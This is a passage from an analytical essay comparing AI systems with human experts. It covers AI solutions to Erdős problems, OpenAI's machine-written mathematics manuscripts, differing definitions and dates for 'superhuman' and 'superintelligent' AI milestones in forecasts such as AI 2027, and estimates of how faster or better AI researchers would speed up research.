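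Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. These brought the total to five of the 68:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total and amount to a small experiment in best-of-N with a verifier that accepts no false proofs. Three attempts each were enough to solve problems 548 and 571, though a single attempt would probably have failed. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, which make up most of the list, and solved none. If its average chance of success per attempt on these had been as high as 2%, it would have had about a 97% chance of solving at least one. A few more attempts at the same price would therefore be unlikely to solve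 the remaining conjectures.

A newer, unreleased OpenAI model solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, counted 17 solved by 29 October, many of them by that model. The count includes solutions from outside the test.

### Too hard for people, or neglected by them?

A problem can stay open for fifty years because nobody is able to solve it, or because only a few people have looked at it briefly. A language model that solves a neglected problem has given it the attention that experts didn't, which is easy for a model to do. To show that it can solve harder problems than experts can, a model would have to solve one that they had seriously tried and failed to solve.

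Adamczewski and Bloom describe many of the Erdős problems that AI solved as obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular. They say the solutions were simple changes to well-known techniques. Bloom thinks that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five problems as important and difficult as the 68.

Mathematicians had not neglected Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, as do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets in which it was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, with enough numbers, the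 largest can be less than any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

This is probably the best evidence so far that a language model has produced better work than the best human experts. The problem was famous, specialists had published partial results on it for decades, and a proof checker confirmed the answer. Astra succeeded in two of its four attempts, so its success didn't depend on making thousands of attempts, although it may have tried many ideas within each.

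The problem may still have been within human ability. Experts may have spent much of their effort trying to prove a false conjecture. The same may be true of problem 74, where Erdős and two colleagues suspected the opposite of what Astra found, and the argument turned out to be elementary. Bloom also followed the disproof of problem 1 and restated it in terms he found more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods.

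Some problems may also stay unsolved because nobody has asked a model to try them. On 1 August 2026, before Epoch AI published its test, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that his company's public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that often someone only had to ask a model the right question. Alpöge's claim needs an independent check, and his company competes with OpenAI. It's also easier to choose the right problems after someone else has shown that a model can solve them. If he is right, though, an existing model could have found several of the solutions, but nobody had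 asked it to.

Some of the solutions do seem to have contributed new ideas. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques helped solve other important problems. A solution that other mathematicians can build on is more valuable than a correct answer to one neglected question. Professional Go and chess players similarly learned moves and plans from machines.

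A direct test would compare people and models at equal cost. The $220,000 that Epoch AI spent on Astra might pay two mathematicians for a year. Given how long specialists had worked on many of the 68 problems, few people would expect those two to solve five of them. So Astra is at least much cheaper and faster on problems this hard. Nobody knows whether a hundred specialists with ten years and a shared plan would have found the same proofs, because nobody has organised such an effort.

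### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and has revised 14 others. In November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the papers, which a few have found unreadable. The Infobae article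 quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. The collection may contain more results that surpass the best human work than all earlier AI work combined, but nobody yet knows how much of it is right, new and important.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

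The same model had already produced the work behind OpenAI's most famous claim. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions always stay well behaved. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to one case of the problem. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a proof that the equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI told reporters that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

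Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, dispute how OpenAI reached its result. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports their allegation that the company had access to their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegation.

The dispute affects how the model compares with people. If the model started with only the published literature, it did in four days what specialists had not managed in decades. If it started with the ideas of two people who were already making progress, much of its contribution may have been to finish first. The cost also matters, because $15 million would pay for far more human effort than most mathematical problems ever receive.

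### From answering questions to doing research

All these problems came with a precise statement, but most researchers have to find their own questions. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not find them. There is much less evidence on whole research projects, and it is less favourable to language models.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished machine learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original projects rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to settle anything, and the judges were assessing work that competed with their own. Still, one would expect this result from a system that is fast at tasks with clear tests. Code either runs or fails, but researchers have to persuade other experts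 that their question was worth asking and that their experiments answered it.

The table sorts the results by the main advantage each one supports. Nobody recorded how much human effort went into the open problems.

| Result | Human reference | Resources | Who or what checked it | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Rust | Sumner's estimate for three engineers | AI: 11 days, $165,000; people: about a year | Test suite, then users | Speed, and probably cost |
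| ICPC 2025 | Best student team | Five hours each | Contest judges | Speed |
| Mathematical olympiad, 2025 | School students | Same time limit | Organisers | None over the best students |
| AtCoder optimisation | Top contestants | Same time limit | Automatic scoring | Unclear, as each side has won |
| Political persuasion | Elite debaters | AI's replies were faster and five times longer | Participants' ratings | Speed, with a tie at human pace |
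| Charity donations | Professional canvassers | AI's speed was unrestricted | Money donated | Speed or quality |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Mathematicians since the problems arose | AI: $220,000 for five solutions; people: unknown | Lean | Speed and cost, and possibly quality |
| 722 manuscripts | Published mathematics | AI: about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result; people: unknown | Lean for about 42% of main results | Possibly quality, if the results hold |
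| Navier–Stokes claim | Specialists on the problem | AI: 88 hours, allegedly $15 million; people: decades | OpenAI | Disputed |
| Machine-learning papers | Original researchers | Not comparable | Original researchers | None in the finished papers |

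## Which kind of advantage do forecasts predict?

Forecasters who predict "superhuman" AI mostly mean systems that match the best people while working faster and more cheaply. Only a few of their milestones require work that no person could produce, and it is hard to tell from the names which ones do.

### The milestones in *AI 2027*

Several of these names became popular through a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that automates its own research and has a superintelligence by December 2027. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four stages along the way.

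A *superhuman coder* can do "the job of the best human coder" in AI research faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. Under the full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times faster than the best coder. The later stages keep these requirements for speed, number and cost but require higher quality or greater breadth.

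| Milestone | Quality | Breadth | Human-only time to next milestone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Best coder | Coding for AI research | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Best AI researcher | All AI research | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far above the best | All AI research | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
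| Artificial superintelligence | Far above the best | Every cognitive task | – |

The last column estimates how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help or more computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to do most of the research, so their median forecast for the whole progression was only about a year.

"Far above the best" means that the gap between the superintelligent researcher and the company's best researcher is twice the gap between the best and the median, measured in doublings of the value of their work. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), the AI's work has to be worth sixteen times the best researcher's (four doublings).

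The estimate of 19 years follows from this definition and two guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an AI would match the company's median researcher after about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 rate, and the best researcher after 5 more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. In their model, crossing a gap twice as large multiplies the total by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would add 60 years.

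The calculation assumes that AI keeps improving along the same curve after it passes the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the best researchers are so far ahead of ordinary ones that people are probably nowhere near the limit. That is a reasonable argument that AI could surpass the best humans, but it does little to show how hard that would be. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and they think the upper end of a million years is probably too high.

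The companion *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the speed and cost requirements separately. It starts with an AI that could already do nearly all of a leading company's coding at human speed and cost, then estimates how long developers would take to make it 30 times faster and cheap enough to run in the required numbers. Lifland's median was 6.9 months, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months, and Jurkovic's was 6 months. A group of professional forecasters estimated 13.5 months.

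So these forecasters expected a human-level AI coder to become fast and cheap within months, but thought people working without AI help would need decades to make an AI researcher far better than the best humans. The comparison is rough because they assumed that computing power keeps growing for the first estimate and stays fixed for the second.

### The same names with new definitions

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the superhuman coder milestone with an *automated coder*, which can take over all of a company's coding using 5% of its computing power. The automated coder only has to get as much done as the human coders would without AI. It doesn't have to match the best coder or work 30 times faster, so many mediocre copies could qualify if they finished the same projects.

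The definition of a superhuman AI researcher no longer includes multiples of 30. The AI now has to match a research staff in which everyone is as good as the best person, while using 1% of the company's computing power to choose and interpret experiments. Because the name hasn't changed, a reader who compares a forecast from April 2025 with one from 2026 could easily miss the new definition.

A new milestone, *top-expert-dominating AI*, is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The detailed version requires a system that could automate 95% of the jobs Americans do remotely, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Half of the country's AI computing power must be enough to automate any tenth of those jobs at once. The milestone is mostly about doing a wide range of work at expert quality and limited cost.

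AI Futures Project still defines superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, but it now measures the gap in standard deviations. If the best human is 2.5 standard deviations above the median, or about one person in 160, the AI has to be 7.5 above the median. On a bell curve, only about one person in 31 trillion would be that good, so the definition involves imagining people drawn from many parallel Earths.

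The group has since changed its dates several times. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

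They moved their dates earlier after METR, whose researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reported that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%.

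### Definitions that combine several advantages

Other forecasters combine several advantages in one phrase. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The cost requirement is clear, but "better" might include "faster", and "human workers" might mean typical workers or the best ones. AI Futures Project's summary shortens the phrase to "outperforming humans in every possible task", which leaves out cost.

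In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he meant millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. The Nobel comparison is about quality, but the idea is impressive mostly because of the speed and the number of copies, since even a country of ordinary graduates would be remarkable if they thought a hundred times faster than other people.

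OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition by doing better work or by doing the same work so cheaply that nobody would hire a person.

The forecasting site Metaculus needs checkable criteria for its questions. For its question about the first general AI system, a single system must assemble a complicated model car, reach set scores on exam questions and programming problems, and pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person. These criteria test for broad competence, so a system could meet them slowly and at enormous expense, without surpassing the best people at anything.

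Morris and colleagues' 2023 percentile scale also has no speed or price requirement. A second axis records whether a system reaches its level in one narrow area or across many. Of all these definitions, the scale comes closest to measuring only quality and breadth, but it gives no dates for reaching each level.

### Experts with the tools of 2010

Genewein and colleagues set the most demanding threshold. They define superintelligence as AI that, in virtually every field, reliably outperforms "tens of thousands of well-coordinated expert-level humans" who spend ten years on a single problem, and finishes in a tenth of the time or less. They compare the human group to an entire research field or a large corporation.

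The imaginary experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010. The fixed date keeps the human baseline from changing as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues say it also rules out building a superintelligence first, because the group could not do so with 2010 technology.

However, the limit applies only to the people. A machine that has read everything published since 2010 has an advantage that comes from other people's work. Since 2021, for example, scientists have been able to predict the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold, a specialised AI program from DeepMind. A mediocre AI agent that knew how to run AlphaFold might beat a large group of experts from 2010 at this task without having any new ideas. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same scientific knowledge but not let the people use AI.

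Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence as a system that does as well alone as with a large group of people helping. They thought this could be a considerably higher threshold, because people with AI tools might achieve much more than either could separately. They kept the comparison with 2010, partly because people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

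AI Futures Project avoids the moving reference by comparing AI without people to people without AI. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates how much faster AI would make the engineers by then, and Kokotajlo's median is 20 times. An AI can therefore pass the milestone while people and AI together do far better than the AI alone.

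### Should people be the yardstick at all?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object to using human levels as the standard. They say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good only compared with other people, who are bad at chess. Evolution fitted people for a small range of tasks, and there is no reason the most useful machines should have the same range. They also doubt that one system should do everything, since a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will probably be worse at each task than a specialized system.

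They propose measuring how quickly a system learns new skills, including useful ones that people can't acquire. Most forecasts instead consider how quickly a system finishes a task it already knows how to do. Their definition still includes the ability to learn to "exceed humans at any task humans can do", so it partly relies on comparison with humans. They also leave open how to decide which tasks beyond human ability are useful.

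For some purposes, a comparison with people is the right measure, such as when an employer is choosing between a person and a machine, even if both are far from perfect. The objection is much stronger for milestones above the best human performance, where forecasters have to extend a scale based on differences between people.

In chess, the threshold on that scale depends heavily on the people chosen. Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. If a typical professional is rated 2,500, a player twice as far above Carlsen as Carlsen is above the professional would need a rating of 3,646. If a typical professional is rated 2,300, that player would need 4,046. The best chess programs are rated around 3,600, though on separate lists that aren't directly comparable, so programs that no person can beat might still not count as "superintelligent" at chess. AI Futures Project tries to standardise the median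 professional by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task.

### One system, fifteen milestones

Suppose System C can do any mental work as well as the best expert in the relevant field, but never better. It works 30 times faster than the expert, costs a hundredth as much per task, and has no robot body. The table breaks each definition into parts and applies it to System C.

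| Milestone | Quality | Speed, cost and number | Breadth | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, *AI 2027* | Best coder | 30 times faster; 30 copies per researcher on 5% of computing | AI coding | Unclear |
| Superhuman AI researcher, *AI 2027* | Best researcher | Same | AI research | Unclear |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, *AI 2027* | Far above the best | Same | AI research | Fails |
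| Automated coder, 2025 | Enough to replace the staff | Staff's output on 5% of computing | AI coding | Meets |
| Superhuman AI researcher, 2025 | Best researcher | Output of an all-star staff on 1% of computing | AI research | Meets |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Top experts | A tenth of remote jobs on half of US AI computing | Nearly all mental tasks | Meets, with enough computers |
| AI Futures Project's superintelligence | Far above the best | Enough copies to automate jobs | Nearly all mental tasks | Fails |
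| AI Impacts' survey | "Better" than workers | Cheaper | Every task | Unclear |
| Amodei's "country of geniuses" | Above a Nobel Prize winner | 10 to 100 times faster; millions of copies | Most relevant fields | Probably meets, with enough computers |
| OpenAI's general intelligence | "Outperform humans" | Not stated | Most valuable work | Probably meets |
| Metaculus's general AI | Set test scores | Not stated | Conversation, exams, code, model car | Unclear without a robot |
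| Morris and colleagues' virtuoso level | 99th percentile | Not stated | Narrow or general | Meets |
| Morris and colleagues' superhuman level | Above everyone | Not stated | Narrow or general | Fails |
| Genewein and colleagues' general intelligence | Median person | Not stated | Most mental tasks | Meets |
| Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence | Above large expert groups | 10 times faster | Virtually all tasks | Fails alone; unclear in large numbers |

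System C does worst on definitions that require better work than the best person's, and lowering its price would not change that. One result is unclear because AI Impacts' phrase includes physical tasks, and another because C is better than nearly all workers but only equal to the best.

The requirement for a superhuman coder is hard to meet because of its cost. Thirty copies per researcher, each working 30 times faster than a human, would do 900 times as much work as the human staff. At a hundredth of the human price per task, this would cost nine times the research payroll. The company is allowed to spend only 5% of its computing budget on this, so the budget would have to be at least 180 times the payroll. Lifland and Jurkovic also give a shorter version of the requirement, which C easily meets, under which tasks have to be done 30 times faster and 30 times more cheaply.

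The 2025 milestones are much easier to afford. Replacing the coders with C would cost 1% of their pay. Even under the stricter limit for researchers, the company would only have to spend as much on computing as it would pay a staff of top researchers, and a leading AI company probably spends that much.

Genewein and colleagues say that a system like C, at expert level across many fields but not above it, would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two thresholds. Many copies of C might go further. Thirty thousand experts do 300,000 years of work in a decade, and 10,000 copies of C could do the same amount in one year. That would meet the speed requirement, but the copies would also have to divide the problem and combine their results better than a well-coordinated group of people, and C's description doesn't settle whether they could.

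### Why speed and quality end up in one milestone

Most forecasters want to predict when AI will change the economy or take over research, so they have a good reason to combine the two advantages in one milestone. System B, which writes better plans than any chemist but costs a million dollars per plan, would have little effect on most laboratories, as would a free system that writes bad plans. A milestone that requires expert quality at a low price is a better sign of when companies will start replacing people.

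Forecasters can also extrapolate trends in cost and speed, such as the falling price of a given level of performance or the length of tasks in METR's time horizons. In August, AI Futures Project added two more measures, the revenue of leading AI companies and the amount by which AI speeds up their engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. On these estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028.

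No comparable series exists for work above the human ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland say it is fairly easy to measure how much less computing newer methods need to match an old result. It is harder to measure how much more computing the old methods would need to match a new result, and perhaps no amount would be enough. Carlsen, they say, could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. The harder measurement would show gains in quality, whereas the easier one tracks cost.

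Even trends in time horizons may be misleading. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was 10 years, while Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons exaggerate what AI can do at work, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. His evidence concerns ordinary research work, so it casts doubt on forecast dates for both expert-level milestones and superintelligence.

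### Comparing the dates

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, AI Impacts' survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | Median 2047 |
| 2023, same survey | All occupations fully automatable | Median 2116 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Likeliest year 2027; medians 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2030 (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Medians late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) |
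| April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, 2025 definition | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date slipped by more than a year between April and December 2025. His forecast changed by more than that, because the December date was for an automated coder, an easier milestone than the superhuman coder he forecast in April. The change in November 2026 was also larger than it looks, because a superhuman researcher has to do everything an automated coder can and more.

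Forecasters can also seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose one expects a coder as good as the best engineer, at human speed and cost, in January 2028, and another expects a version 30 times faster and cheaper in August 2028. If getting from the first coder to the second takes 6.9 months, as Lifland estimates, the two forecasters agree.

Forecasts of "superintelligence" are harder to compare because the word is used for different systems. thezvi sees a substantial chance of it in 2027, but he applies the word to systems that could automate AI research or do all digital tasks, both of which AI Futures Project places below superintelligence. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an account of an interview in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029, meaning AI that is smarter, faster and cheaper than people in every field. thezvi's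 date is therefore for systems like C, while Kokotajlo's is for systems far beyond it.

Different definitions can't fully explain why forecasts differ. An AI that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, yet the median dates for the two questions in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey gave a year and asked for the probability of a milestone, or gave a probability and asked for the year. AI Futures Project cites this effect of question wording as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the subject. Since August 2026, its own forecasts have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible. A later date from someone who expects governments to intervene may therefore reflect politics more than technology.

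Every dated milestone here that clearly requires better work than the best person's also requires large amounts of it at an affordable cost, so none of the dates applies to a slow, expensive machine like System B. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture may already be better than the best human's work, but it doesn't satisfy any of these forecasts.

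## Does research gain more from faster researchers or better ones?

Forecasters usually combine speed and quality in one milestone, but the two help research in different ways. A faster researcher finishes each step sooner, while a better one may need fewer steps. Which helps more depends on what is slowing the research.

Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code and the other half running experiments and interpreting them. If an AI makes the coding 100 times faster, a project that took 100 days takes 50.5, so research goes about twice as fast. Making the coding a million times faster would add almost nothing, because the other 50 days remain. If coding takes up a share *f* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, then

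overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's Law. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to do an AI company's coding about 100 times faster, and they estimate that this would make its research on better algorithms 5 times faster. By the formula, coding would have to take up about 81% of the work. They get to 5 by assuming that the company would reorganise its research around cheap coding:

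| Change | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrate computing power on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Run smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Waste less computing power | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Test more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first change is the largest. Today, giving all of a company's chips to a team that has a fifth of them would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. Those figures fit a team that spends about 58% of its time coding. If coding became 100 times faster, the same increase in chips would make the team nearly 5 times faster, so it would make sense to give them all to whichever project mattered most. The AI coders could also check each experiment for bugs beforehand, watch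 it overnight and stop it once the result was clear.

Together the factors give a speedup of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5. They call it a guess, and it should be treated with caution because the same method gave a speedup of 417 for the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. They thought that was far too high and settled on 25, relying mainly on surveys of researchers.

### What happened when programmers got faster

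Software companies have already made coding much faster, so their records show how much of the gain reaches the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools.

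The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, an increase of 109%. Output was also rising for company-wide reasons, so the researchers compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with colleagues' change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start and one stricter method gives an average effect of only about 14%.

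Reviewing then became the bottleneck. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI programs reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss faults nobody had noticed yet.

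Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. Developers made 180% more *commits* (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in how much people used them. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, adds that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, since those agents can't release software themselves.

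Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with fresh human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and assembling it. If 1% more code would normally raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, then in their model even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, and 2.8 times as much code would give nearly all of that gain. The limit under Amdahl's Law was a doubling because people could spend the time they saved on the rest of the work. The 26% limit is calculated with no extra effort in the later stages, though Demirer and colleagues accept that real developers would shift some of their time.

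Both studies support the bottleneck argument, but research differs from software development. A laboratory may have to wait for experiments as well as reviewers, which could make the loss larger. Counting releases also gives a trivial app the same weight as an important one, whereas in research one result can be worth more than thousands of others. Neither study tests what would happen if an AI had better ideas than people about what to build.

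### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) ask how much research would suffer if researchers were slower. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, compares three AI companies. An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
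| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix after rapid hiring | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year. They get no extra computing power, so each of those working years comes with a fiftieth of the computing available in a calendar year.

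Greenblatt expects NormalCorp to match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, with 50 times as much working time, more researchers and better ones. If the first step makes progress at least 10 times faster, he argues, the second should too, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks automated researchers would barely speed up AI research should therefore also think SlowCorp could make nearly a year's progress in a week.

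The second step has to multiply the staff by 50 to gain about as much as the first gains by multiplying it by 5, because extra workers help less and less. Greenblatt assumes that multiplying the staff by *n* multiplies the labour by *n*ᵏ, where *k* would be 1 if people could divide the work perfectly. He uses a *k* of 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. Labour therefore grows by a factor of 3.1 in the first step (5 to the power 0.7) and 3.2 in the second (50 to the power 0.3).

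These figures suggest that extra speed helps much more than extra staff. Together, fifty times the speed (a factor of 50) and fifty times the staff (a factor of 3.2) give about 160 times as much labour, before counting any improvement in quality. Greenblatt's guess of 20 is much lower because it allows for the company having no more computing power than before.

He considers several reasons why the two steps might differ. People find it hard to get anything started in a week, and he agrees that this probably makes SlowCorp look worse than it should. A few excellent researchers may also matter more than a good average. SlowCorp loses all its best people, while AutomatedCorp gains more people of a kind NormalCorp already had. He replies that a symmetric version would give AutomatedCorp some researchers far better than any person, but he left them out to keep the example easy to imagine.

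Another objection is that companies have already balanced their spending on researchers and chips, so adding far more of only one might help little. A wheat farm that lost 99% of its water would be ruined, but one with 100 times as much water would grow little more wheat. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is so finely balanced, because the computing power available to AI researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years and they kept finding uses for it.

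One reader of *Slow corporations* replied that the thing to count is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, rather than its total computing power. That number has grown much less, because the models have grown too. Greenblatt answered that a company with fast researchers and few chips could aim for a smaller model. He estimated that this might set the company back a little over four years' worth of progress in algorithms, which it could soon make up. The reader found the plan plausible but doubted that small experiments could replace large ones in general, since researchers could hardly have invented reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019.

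A different reader pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher but wouldn't know what to do with them, because everyone developed their methods with far fewer. It would fail partly because it was unprepared, which isn't evidence about the value of faster researchers. A fair comparison would need a SlowCorp that had always worked under those conditions, and the reader couldn't imagine what its research would look like. This seems to be the most serious problem with the argument, because it undermines the only intuition behind the estimate.

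In his best reply, Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are all of middling ability. To them, NormalCorp would be the automated company of the future, and they could argue just as confidently that it would be no great improvement. Without specific evidence that the benefits of faster thinking run out at about human speed, people have no reason to think their own doubts are better founded than the aliens'. This is a good argument against assuming a limit, but it doesn't show whether the right number is 5, 10 or 20.

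### Choosing better experiments

The three companies differ in speed, numbers and quality all at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland separate these in one of their estimates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Change | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 times |
| The company has 30 times as many workers | 3 times |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times |
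| The workers are less varied | 0.25 to 0.95 times |

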